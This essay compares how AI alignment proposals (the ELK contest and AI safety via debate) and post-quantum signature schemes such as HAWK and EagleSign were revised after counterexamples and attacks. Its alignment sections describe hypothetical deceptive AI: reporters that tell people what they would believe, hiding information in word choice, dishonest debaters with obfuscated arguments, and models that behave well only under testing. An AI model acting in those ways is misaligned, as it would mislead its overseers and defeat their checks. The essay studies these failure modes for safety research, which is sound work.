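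Their guiding principle is that either player must be able to become more precise on request, as a mathematician can expand an informal proof. The principle also protects the builder from bad criticism. Christiano once told a failure story in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. The story was impossible, because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. He revised it by giving the AI a model that was simpler than an atomic one but still alien to people, and the original difficulty came back. So critics can also revise when challenged, and this revision was fair because the objection had never depended on the impossible detail.

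Some vagueness remains in the rules. Christiano admits that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", because he hasn't defined what counts as a plausible story or said which facts about the world an algorithm may rely on. He and his co-authors also have no formal definition of what it means for an AI to know something. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the paper, a team member conceded that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". He defended such terms on the grounds that they are used only to judge particular counterexamples. As long as every strategy fails in a case where the AI obviously knows better, nobody needs to decide the borderline cases.

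That defence works while the strategies keep failing. If a strategy survived all the obvious counterexamples, the players would have to argue about borderline ones, and the undefined terms would start to matter. Christiano compares his position to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions. But he notes that nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world the way a theorist can specify every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly.

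A more basic complaint is that the breaker wins too easily. She may assume that a neural network reasons in a way that no real network does, which forces the builder to abandon a strategy that might have worked in practice. Christiano accepts that his stories are unrealistic, but replies that a technique that fails on simple kinds of reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones, and that failures in very capable systems may come too suddenly for developers to respond. These arguments justify using the game to look for a very reliable method, but not treating a defeat in the game as evidence that a method would fail on the next model.

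*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends treating the game as cooperative, since both players want to find a safe design. This encourages honesty as well as courtesy, because a builder who only wanted to win would have an incentive to keep his strategy vague.

### A contest with a list of known counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to play the builder by proposing ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It also gave another 24 entrants $1,000 each for honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000.

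To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the centre had listed so far, so an entrant could not use one design against the patient simulator and another against the careful thief. Yudkowsky had similarly asked for one setting of amplification's variables that answered all his objections together.

The judges also considered what the breaker had to assume to defeat each new proposal. Several entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers varied with what was really happening, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. A simulator could get round this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing any world that fitted the video. The breaker needed no new assumption for this, so the best of these proposals got only an honourable mention.

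Others suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped a separate AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, and proposals that allowed this also won no prize. Some entrants prevented it by removing the wording and requiring consistent answers. To defeat their proposals, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could freely change its answers about some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, without contradicting anything else. The centre considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded these proposals prizes.

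One winner used the idea that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until he is too quick for the camera to catch. An honest reporter would describe the last two attempts in nearly the same way, but a simulator would suddenly change its answer from "stolen" to "safe". The breaker responded that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers could also change suddenly.

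The contest graded attacks by the assumptions they needed, much as cryptographers grade attacks by the computation they need. Assumptions are a much rougher measure, and the centre said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Still, a failed proposal could earn $20,000 if breaking it required more assumptions.

### From a game to a mathematical programme

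Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance of major progress within a year at 25%, and the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. According to a later review in the comments on the announcement, the problem was still open.

The centre moved on to a more mathematical plan. It now wants to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure and use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. David Matolcsi, who had worked on the plan, wrote a critique in 2025 after leaving. The centre published an introduction to it, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, on its website and recommended the critique to readers.

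Matolcsi worried particularly about which facts researchers may take for granted in an explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But researchers who accept that as a brute fact need a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we test it" too, since a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. He noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it had solved this one. Christiano replied in 2026 that the centre no longer treats any fact about a model's own computation as inexplicable, and that its new answers are bolder and easier to prove wrong.

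Critics of a changing programme can easily end up criticising an old version. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that much of what is now central to the plan was missing when Matolcsi's critique appeared. One specific addition is the matching sampling principle. It states that, for any neural network design, some method of estimating a network's average behaviour from its internal numbers does at least as well as running the network on random inputs, on average over networks whose internal numbers are random. The centre has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple kind of network. Mathematicians can check that result and try to extend it to other kinds, which nobody could have done with a general hope of explaining networks.

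Other parts of the plan have not become more precise. One component is meant to detect when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons, which would help with deception. The same researcher says that nobody has turned this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. He also says that continued failure to understand even simple examples of structured networks should count against the programme.

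### Debate and its revisions

Debate is the other proposal whose supporters have revised it openly. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, with each trying to win. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side the advantage.

They supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win in a long board game. The judge can't examine every line of play, but the other debater can name Black's best reply, the first can answer it, and they can continue until the judge only has to check the final position. If the claim is true and both sides play perfectly, the first debater always has an answer. A judge who can only check a short proof can settle problems in the class called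 NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger and which includes many such games.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels. This showed that competition could produce informative evidence, but pixels can't be ambiguous in the way words can.

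Beth Barnes and Christiano organised human debates at OpenAI, mostly about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could use a vague term and decide what it meant only after seeing how the opponent attacked it (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, 2020). A vague alignment proposal is hard to refute for the same reason. To fix this, they added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has to commit to a meaning because it doesn't know which one will be convenient later.

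The experiments also exposed a fault that better rules of questioning did not fix. Later in 2020 Barnes and Christiano, who had both been trying to make debate work, described it as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater offers an argument with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if she challenges a step at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. If the judge instead rejected any argument that an opponent said was flawed somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound 1,000-step argument by making the same claim.

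This counterexample is hard to patch because it depends on what the debaters can compute, rather than on the debate's format. It arises naturally with large numbers. A mathematician can often show quickly that a huge number has factors without being able to find any. If her opponent claims that the number has none, and divides the possible factors into a million ranges, she knows that one range contains a factor but can't say which.

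*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addressed a related weakness. The 2018 theorem assumed that an honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation, meaning an amount that multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. No real system could do this. In the 2023 version, the honest debater can win with computation that grows far more slowly, even against a dishonest opponent with exponential resources. The protocol also covers AI systems that behave partly at random, and it needs only a few human judgements.

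To get this result, they gave up much of the earlier theorem's range. The result applies when there is a step-by-step procedure for answering the question, built partly from human judgements, that the honest debater has enough compute to carry out. The debater can then check each step against its own working. A model that reached the right answer by something like intuition, with no such procedure to follow, could still lose to an obfuscated argument.

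The same three researchers addressed that case in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low.

In the example with one false step among 1,000, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. Those estimates are accurate, given what either side knows, and they also imply that one step is probably wrong. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't point to a bad estimate. The estimator can therefore avoid accepting the conclusion without finding the error, and needs roughly as much computing power as the prover.

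The result depends on an assumption of stability. A sound argument with 1,000 essential steps might also receive 99.9% for each step, and the prover would have to show that the right figure was slightly higher every time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that the conclusion doesn't depend on such tiny differences. Their theorem covers a question only if some argument for the true answer is stable in this way. A long mathematical proof in which any single error is fatal may not qualify, unless the prover can restate it with some redundancy.

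This is progress because the obfuscated argument now defeats the protocol only under a condition its designers have stated. A critic can look for important questions whose best arguments are unstable. She can also ask whether training would produce debaters who follow the strategies in the theorem, which the theorem doesn't establish.

These revisions do not remove an older objection. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how both debate and amplification could fail. An AI might learn a model of the physical world through a search too large for anyone to break into pieces, and debaters would then have no way to pass that knowledge to a judge. The AI assistants in the vault failed because of the same gap between learning and explaining. A protocol can reduce the work an honest debater must do to win, but the debaters still have to express what they know in claims that a person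 can assess.

### Tests on real systems

In both programmes, the people who wanted a proposal to succeed also published the most damaging counterexamples to it, and the next version had to deal with them. That makes the revisions more trustworthy than private changes would be, but it doesn't make up for missing experiments. Christiano expects practical work to outweigh theory by orders of magnitude, even if somebody finds a very good algorithm on paper. He gave a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights remain to be found and only empirical work will matter.

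Debate has the better experimental record. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

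Those mixed results matter more for the original purpose of debate. People will want help judging a very capable AI mainly because it reasons better than they do. Hiding a story from the judge tests only what happens when the AI has read something the judge hasn't. Also, neither team trained its debaters through long competition to find whatever arguments would win. A model trained that way would be much more likely to discover obfuscated arguments, so it would be a harder test of the 2025 protocol.

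## What do cryptographers do when a scheme is changed after criticism?

Khan's and Kenton's teams tested debate before Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published their 2025 protocol. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to decide how far the results of those experiments apply to the new protocol. Cryptographers regularly face this kind of question, because designers often change a scheme after others have spent years analysing it.

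Cryptographers accept that a changed scheme can keep some of the credit it earned before. If a team adds a few rounds of scrambling to a cipher, most of what critics learned about the old version remains true. NIST therefore lets designers make small changes, known as tweaks, at fixed points in its competitions, and reserves the right to refuse large ones.

### What NIST counts as a small change

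NIST's *Evaluation Process*, in its 2016 call for submissions, ruled out any change to an algorithm during the first round of review, which NIST expected to last 12 to 18 months. NIST set this rule because its resources were limited and it wanted "to avoid moving evaluation targets".

Before the second round, teams could make minor changes for security or efficiency if they justified them in writing. NIST would refuse any change that it decided "would significantly affect the design of the algorithm, requiring a major re-evaluation". If NIST accepted a change, the team had to supply new code and a new written description by a deadline, so that critics could study the revised version throughout the next round.

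NIST also refused changes proposed by third parties. Under that rule, a sympathetic reader's suggestion that Hugh should have auditors would count as a change to the proposal only if Christiano submitted it.

Dustin Moody (2019) repeated this wording on NIST's public forum, in *Guidelines for submitting tweaks for 2nd round candidates*, and asked each team for a short document listing its modifications. Four entries in that round were mergers of earlier submissions, which might have let a team bring in a new design under an old name. Moody required each merged scheme to stay "in the span of the two original submissions", meaning it had to combine elements already in them.

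In the next set of guidelines, *Guidelines for submitting tweaks for Third Round Finalists and Candidates*, Moody (2020) expected the seven finalists to make only minor modifications and gave the eight alternates more latitude. He warned that larger changes might show that an algorithm was "not mature enough for standardization for some time". A team that still needs to redesign its scheme in the third round probably doesn't understand it well enough for others to rely on it.

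NIST's *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026) applied nearly the same warning to the nine signature schemes that remained in a later competition. NIST said that significant changes, other than those it had asked for, may signal that an algorithm is "not mature enough for standardization at this time".

None of these documents limits how large a minor change can be, so NIST has to use its judgement. Critics have also accused NIST itself of changing the targets. NIST sorts schemes into five categories of strength, and the 2016 call recommended that each team offer at least one set of parameters above category 3. In July 2020 NIST "strongly encouraged" teams to reach category 5. Bernstein, replying to Moody on the forum, asked whether teams should aim even higher "in case the goalposts move again". Moody answered that the call had set evaluation criteria, not rules,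 and that category 5 was not required.

Bernstein also objected to NIST's policy on parameters that turn out to be too weak. NIST had promised not to reject a scheme merely because its designers chose its parameters badly. It would move those parameters to a lower security category and perhaps ask for stronger ones. Bernstein thought this rewarded risky choices, because a team could win praise for small, fast parameters and lose only those parameters if someone broke them.

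### Which earlier analysis still counts

The effect of a change depends on what the designers alter. If they only raise a parameter, critics can usually put the new number into a formula for how much computation each known attack needs. By 2020, for example, an improved attack had pushed the signature scheme Rainbow below the strength its designers claimed. NIST let Rainbow continue but said the team must adjust the parameters before the scheme could be ready for standardization. Larger parameters restore the margin against known attacks but can't guarantee much against a better one.

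Adding rounds is similar. The Keccak Team raised the number of rounds in its main function from 18 to 24 for the second round of the SHA-3 competition. An attack on four rounds works as well as before, but it now covers a smaller fraction of the design. The extra margin requires a third more computation.

Replacing or adding a component takes more care, because critics have to find out which earlier results depended on it. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, found a fault that would call for such a change in HAWK, a signature scheme first published in 2022. HAWK's specification claimed guarantees beyond ordinary protection against forgery, some of which should hold even if attackers register public keys they chose themselves. Dao showed that this claim fails for HAWK "exactly as specified", because the program that verifies signatures hardly checks whether a key is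 valid. The obvious fix would be to add checks. Critics would have to study these, but their estimates of how long it takes to recover an honest user's secret key would not change.

A change to the underlying assumption is the most serious kind, because a security proof usually shows only that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some other problem. HAWK's designers introduced a new problem, "one more SVP" (SVP stands for "shortest vector problem"). The solver receives the public key and a supply of short vectors, and must produce another short vector that doesn't follow trivially from them. They proved that anyone who could forge a HAWK signature could solve this problem.

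Ludo Pulles, one of the designers, later showed in a talk that the problem used in the proof, as worded in the first round, had a trivial solution. The wording excluded answers obtained by multiplying a supplied vector by certain simple factors, but it allowed the vector (1, 0). That vector is short enough to count as a solution because its length depends on two secret polynomials that HAWK deliberately keeps small. Writing down (1, 0) does not forge a signature, but the proof had shown only that forgery was at least as hard as a problem anyone could solve immediately, so it gave users no assurance.

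According to Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, HAWK's designers patched the faulty definition in the second-round version by classing more of the scheme's public symmetries as trivial, so those symmetries no longer counted as solutions. NIST accepted the revised submission and later advanced it. Earlier work on recovering HAWK's secret key still applied because it never used the faulty definition, but the proof against forgery now depended on a newly worded problem that few people had tried to solve. Saarinen concludes that over HAWK's history, its proofs became more rigorous while the hardness assumptions beneath them became less clean.

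Years of scrutiny of one version don't automatically carry over to the next. When many people with different methods fail to solve a problem, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. If the designers then base the scheme on a different problem, nobody has yet had time to test that one. The earlier failures are still evidence for the new version's security to the extent that an attack on it would also have worked on the old version.

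In practice, NIST has allowed some fairly large revisions and asked critics to look again. In December 2025, Liu (2025) thanked people for analysing the candidates, particularly those with "significant revisions during Round 2", in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. He encouraged them to keep trying to break the schemes and to look for errors in the specifications and proofs. NIST did not treat the revised schemes as entirely new, but it also did not assume that earlier reviews had covered them.

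### Why HAWK's designers withdrew it

NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026, in a status report by Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026). HAWK signs and verifies quickly, produces signatures of only 555 bytes, and needs only whole-number arithmetic. In the same report, as Saarinen quotes it, NIST encouraged further analysis of HAWK's assumptions, particularly the problem of recovering its secret key.

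A lattice is a regular grid of points. HAWK's has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. HAWK's secret key B is a 2 × 2 table of polynomials. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is a kind of mirror image of B. Q records the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them, but not the columns themselves. Anyone who finds a table B′ for which B′\*B′ = Q can sign messages as the key's owner.

The best attack the designers knew of was lattice reduction, which searches for short vectors in one block of dimensions at a time. The computation required grows exponentially with the block size. Bos, Bronchain and colleagues explained in the specification how they had estimated this computation, so anyone with a new attack could evaluate it using the same model.

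One proposed attack on HAWK failed, so HAWK's designers did not have to change anything. In June 2026, four researchers published a method that they thought might recover HAWK keys far faster if four unproven assumptions held. They said they had not tested the assumptions and did not claim to have broken HAWK. Saarinen spent two days implementing the method with the help of AI models. On a toy version of HAWK with polynomials of 8 terms, it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials; with 16 terms, it succeeded in none of 51. He traced the failure to the fourth assumption, and one of the four researchers later acknowledged that an assumption had been invalid.

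Pulles himself took a more promising approach. In 2025, he and Daniël van Gent showed that a suitable extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions, but they did not find one. Van Gent now believes their work was one modest step short of an attack (Leiden University, 2026).

An AI model supplied that step. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. On 28 July, Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, published the details. Writing n for the number of terms in each polynomial, the attack works as follows:

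1. Let τ be the operation that reverses the sign of every odd power in a polynomial. Applied to the secret key, it gives τ(B). The table V = B⁻¹τ(B) measures how the two differ. The attacker can't calculate V directly, because she doesn't know B.
2. V satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients come entirely from the public key. The solutions form a lattice with n dimensions, whereas the earlier attack had to work with 2n, and V is one of the shortest vectors in it. The attacker can find these vectors by searching at most n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time. Checking which entries are odd and which are even then identifies V, apart from its sign.
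3. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns V into a key that works as well as the original.

The table gives the estimated computation needed to recover a key for the two parameter sets that HAWK's designers offered for real use. The number in each set's name is its value of n.

| Parameters | Block size before | Block size after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates |
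| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates |

The attack on HAWK-512 now needed about 2^108 gates, roughly four trillion times fewer than before. That is still far more than anybody can manage, but it counts as a break because NIST requires attacks to need about 2^143 gates even in its weakest category. HAWK-1024 still met that minimum but fell short of the 2^207 required for category 3. These figures were cautious. Using a less rigorous method that the designers had also used, Straznickas and Weis estimated about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^146.5 for HAWK-1024, which would leave HAWK-1024 only just above the minimum.

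Léo Ducas, another of the designers, put it more mildly, telling Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken but that its particular design was less secure than the team had hoped. Both descriptions are accurate. Nobody can forge a HAWK-512 signature, but the scheme is weaker than its designers claimed.

The designers had also published a smaller set of parameters, HAWK-256, as a target for cryptanalysts. Anthropic said the expected work to break it fell from 2^64 to 2^38, although the paper's table starts from 2^62. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys in a few hours each on a single server. Their program then signed a message with the recovered key, and HAWK's official software accepted the signature. Other people could therefore check the attack by running it. On the same day, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES. Nobody could run that attack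 in full, and two Anthropic researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

HAWK's designers had several ways to respond, the simplest of which was to use larger keys. Anthropic estimated that the keys would have to double in size to restore the original security. A smaller increase was not possible because the parameter n must be a power of two, and the next one after 512 is 1024.

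The designers could also have kept HAWK-1024 and claimed less security for it, as NIST's policy on weak parameters allows. But HAWK-1024 lacked HAWK's main attraction, compactness, because its public key and signature together were already about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, a scheme that NIST had standardized. One participant on NIST's forum pointed out the similarity in size, according to a summary of the discussion by the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026).

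A third possibility was to keep the keys small and move HAWK to a different number system. Straznickas and Weis identified some in which the symmetry τ does not exist, so their attack fails. They also described a weaker attack that would still work there, with blocks about 72% as large as the designers had assumed. The move would have removed the known objection, but critics would have had to reconsider most of the security estimates and proofs. NIST probably could not have called that a minor change.

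The team withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the attack became public. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June. According to The Hacker News (2026), the team confirmed that the attack roughly halved the block size and said that the straightforward remedies, such as doubling the parameters or using larger tables of polynomials, would make HAWK uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

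NIST therefore never had to rule on a patch. The deadline for tweaks was still 16 days away, so the team could have submitted one, as the designers of EagleSign and of the early NTRU signatures did after attacks on their schemes. But HAWK's designers had published figures for both size and security, so they couldn't claim the size of the small keys along with the security of the large ones.

The attack on HAWK also shows that surviving years of review is weaker evidence of security than it sounds. The scheme had been public since 2022 and had passed two rounds of the competition. Saarinen points out that the designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. The review was still useful, since van Gent and Pulles had worked out what an attacker would need and NIST had named key recovery as a subject for further study, but nobody had combined the ingredients into an attack.

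If AI models can do this work in days, analysing a changed scheme may take much less effort. That would weaken one of NIST's original reasons for restricting changes, which was that its resources were limited. People would still have to check the results, as the AES attack showed, and critics would still need to know which version they were attacking.

### Merkle's two wagers

Designers can keep their versions separate without a standards body. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key ciphers, based on the knapsack problem. The problem is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. This is generally hard, but it is easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones put together. If the list is 2, 3, 6, 13 and the total is 21, the solver must use 13, which leaves 8, and then 6, which leaves 2.

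The owner keeps an easy list secret and publishes a disguised one. Multiplying each number above by 5 and keeping the remainder after division by 27 gives 10, 15, 3, 11. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits 24. An eavesdropper sees only a total and a list with no helpful order. The owner reverses the multiplication, which turns 24 back into 21, and reads off the bits from the easy list. (Real lists were much longer.)

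Merkle and Hellman also described an iterated version, in which the owner can disguise the list any number of times, using a new multiplier and divisor each time. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the single-iteration version. Adi Shamir did so in 1982, and Merkle paid him.

Shamir's method relied on the easy list being only one disguise away, so it did not settle whether the iterated cipher was secure. Merkle still believed it was and offered $1,000 to anyone who could break it. Ernest Brickell won the money in 1984 with an attack that could undo forty disguises in about an hour on a Cray supercomputer. Because each wager named a version, Merkle could keep defending the iterated cipher for two years without disputing Shamir's result, and Brickell knew what he had to break.

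## Do patched cryptographic schemes survive?

Merkle's iterated cipher survived for two years after his first one was broken, until Brickell broke it too. Other designers have also repaired schemes after attacks. Some of these repairs only made the attack harder, while others removed the weakness behind it. Many of the clearest examples are signature schemes, because each published signature gives an attacker a little more information.

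### How EagleSign gave away its key

In June 2023 a team from two universities in Senegal entered EagleSign in NIST's competition for additional signature schemes. NIST had already chosen a similar scheme, Dilithium, now standardised as ML-DSA. The team presented EagleSign as simpler and faster, partly because it left out rejection sampling, in which the signer discards any signature that would reveal something about the private key and tries again.

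Pulles and Tibouchi, in *Cryptanalysis of EagleSign*, showed what this omission cost. Each signature contains a value z, which the signer calculates as follows:

z = G × (y + c)

G is part of the private key. Anyone can compute the challenge c from the message and the signature. The mask y is a secret random value that the signer chooses anew for each signature. A single signature does not reveal G, because the attacker doesn't know y. But y is as likely to be positive as negative, so over many signatures it averages out to zero.

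The real values are lists of at least 1,024 numbers, but single numbers show how the attack works. Suppose G is 3 and the challenge is always 1 or −1. The attacker multiplies each z by its challenge.

| Secret mask y | Challenge c | Published z | z × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| −5 | 1 | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| −3 | −1 | −12 | 12 |

The last column averages 3, which is the secret. Multiplying by c turns each z into G × y × c + G, and the term containing the mask averages out over many signatures. These four masks happen to cancel exactly. A real attacker needs enough signatures to bring the remaining error below one half, and can then round to the nearest whole number.

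Tibouchi's first attack used only signatures in which one particular entry of the challenge was 1, so it discarded more than 98% of them. It needed between 500,000 and 750,000 signatures for the parameters that the designers had assigned to NIST's category 3. The improved attack used every signature, and with 300 of them it recovered G in all 1,000 trials. For the category 5 parameters, 500 signatures were enough in 82% of trials and 2,000 were enough in all of them. Processing 2,000 signatures took two seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

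One step of EagleSign's security proof treated z as uniformly random and independent of the challenge. In fact, z depends on the challenge, and the attack that broke the scheme exploits this leak.

### Versions 2 and 3

On 10 December 2023, Hounkpevi announced EagleSign-V2 on behalf of the team in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2023). The new formula was z = g × (y + F × c), with g and F both secret. The team also drew the masks from a much larger range and added rejection sampling. Hounkpevi concluded that signatures no longer leaked the private key, but Tibouchi posted an attack less than three and a half hours later.

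EagleSign's new rejection step almost never rejected anything. In the smallest parameter set, it discarded a signature only if some entry came close to the largest total that seven random numbers could reach, which requires all seven to be near their maximum at once. The masks therefore still averaged out to zero, and the same calculation as before now revealed g × F, which is enough to forge a signature on any message.

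The second version was much harder to break than the first. Pulles and Tibouchi recovered g × F in all ten attempts, but each attempt needed 3 billion signatures and took about 18 hours on a large workstation, most of it spent producing the signatures. The attack counts as a break because NIST allows an attacker 2^64 signatures, far more than 3 billion, although few people will ever sign even 3 billion messages with one key.

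This version also had a flawed proof, which included the false claim that, for a given challenge, every z that passed the rejection test was equally likely. Each entry of z is mostly a sum of several random numbers, and such sums cluster around zero, just as the total of seven dice is usually near the middle of its range.

The EagleSign team conceded the flaw on 21 December and promised another variant within days. Hounkpevi, Djimnaibeye and colleagues changed the formula to z = y + G × c in *EagleSignV3*. The earlier versions multiplied the mask by the secret, which made the secret's influence hard to conceal. In the third version the secret only shifts the mask, and a suitable rejection step can hide a shift. Suppose the mask is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100, and the secret shifts it by at most 5 in either direction. If the signer publishes only results between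 −95 and 95, every number in that range is equally likely whatever the shift was. An attacker can then average any number of signatures without learning anything about the shift.

Dilithium already uses this method. In Hounkpevi's thread, Tibouchi had predicted that a proper repair would leave EagleSign as a "less efficient version of ML-DSA". The third version's sizes partly support him. At security level 2, the public key and signature total at least 3,904 bytes, compared with 3,732 for Dilithium, and at level 5 they total 8,768, compared with 7,187. EagleSign's signatures alone are smaller, but the scheme now needs the step it was designed to avoid.

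NIST left EagleSign out of the 14 schemes it advanced in October 2024. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, explained why NIST kept the schemes it did, but not in detail why it dropped the others. The third version of EagleSign may well be secure, but cryptanalysts have less reason to study a scheme that is no longer a candidate.

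### Four NTRU signature schemes and Falcon

An older family of schemes had already gone through much the same sequence. In 2001 Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman published NSS, a signature scheme based on their NTRU encryption method. That same year, Craig Gentry and three colleagues showed how to forge its signatures. The designers revised it, and Gentry and Michael Szydlo broke the revised scheme in 2002. Their attack could recover the whole private key from a few signatures, and its first stage typically needed only four. By then the designers had proposed a replacement, NTRUSign. Gentry and Szydlo warned that some of their methods might also work against NTRUSign, but would need many more signatures.

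In NTRUSign, the private key is a set of short vectors that divide space into compact cells, with the points of a lattice at their corners. The public key describes the same lattice with long vectors, which are little help in finding nearby lattice points. To sign a message, the signer turns it into a point in space and uses the short vectors to find a lattice point close to it. Anyone can check that the signer's point is in the lattice and close enough to the message's point.

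The signatures leak the shape of the secret cell, because the gaps between the messages' points and the lattice points fill a cell of that shape. In two dimensions, the gaps from many signatures, plotted together, would fill a parallelogram whose sides are the secret vectors. Phong Nguyen and Oded Regev recovered the secret vectors in hundreds of dimensions in *Learning a Parallelepiped* (2006). The gaps average to zero, so they used a more sensitive statistic and searched for the directions of the sides by gradient descent. At first they needed 90,000 signatures to recover a key, but they later used symmetries in NTRU lattices to reduce this to about 400.

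NTRUSign's designers already had a countermeasure. In a version submitted to the standards body IEEE in 2003, the signer first moves the message's point by a small secret amount, called a perturbation, so that the gaps fill a shape with many more sides. About half the parameter choices under consideration for the standard did not use perturbations, and Nguyen and Regev's experiments covered only those.

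The version with one perturbation therefore remained unbroken until Léo Ducas and Nguyen published *Learning a Zonotope and More* (2012). They showed that the 2006 method could, unexpectedly, often find the sides of the complicated shape too. They also broke another group's countermeasure, which distorted the cell instead.

| Scheme | Broken in | Signatures needed to recover the key |
|---|---|---|
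| Revised NSS | 2002 | A few |
| NTRUSign without perturbation | 2006 | About 400 |
| NTRUSign with one perturbation | 2012 | About 8,000 |

With a perturbation, the attacker needed about twenty times as many signatures, but each signature still leaked some information. Further perturbations would presumably have raised that number again and made signing slower.

Falcon, which NIST selected in 2022, keeps NTRU's type of key but changes how the signer chooses a lattice point. As Hounkpevi and colleagues explain, it follows a framework by Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The signer picks randomly among nearby lattice points, with probabilities calculated so that the gaps form a round cloud. The cloud looks the same whichever short vectors the signer has, so plotting more signatures does not reveal those vectors. Gentry had helped break NSS, and Hoffstein, who had helped invent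 it, joined Falcon's design team.

This protection requires Falcon to use floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes this arithmetic as notoriously hard to do in constant time, and variations in timing can reveal secrets. A careless programmer could therefore bring back a leak that the mathematics had removed. HAWK's designers set out to avoid floating-point arithmetic.

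### EHT and DEFI

In July 2023, cryptanalysts used the 2012 method again, against EHT, a signature scheme by Martin Feussner and Igor Semaev. Keegan Ryan and Adam Suhl recovered parts of the secret key by observing signatures. Separately, Eamonn Postlethwaite and Wessel van Woerden showed how to forge signatures and solved a challenge that the designers had rated at 80 bits of security.

*EHTv3 and EHTv4 Response to Posted Attacks* (Feussner, 2023) describes a countermeasure for each attack. To stop the leak, the signer makes a large share of the random values in each signature depend on one another. Feussner wrote that this seemed to undermine the theory behind the attack, and reported that the attack revealed nothing in the team's tests. To stop forgeries, anyone checking a signature also applies a statistical test that genuine signatures usually pass and the known forgeries do not.

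These tests show that the known attacks no longer work as published, but someone might still adapt them, as Ducas and Nguyen did against NTRUSign's perturbations. NIST did not advance EHT in October 2024, so it is hard to say whether the repairs would have lasted.

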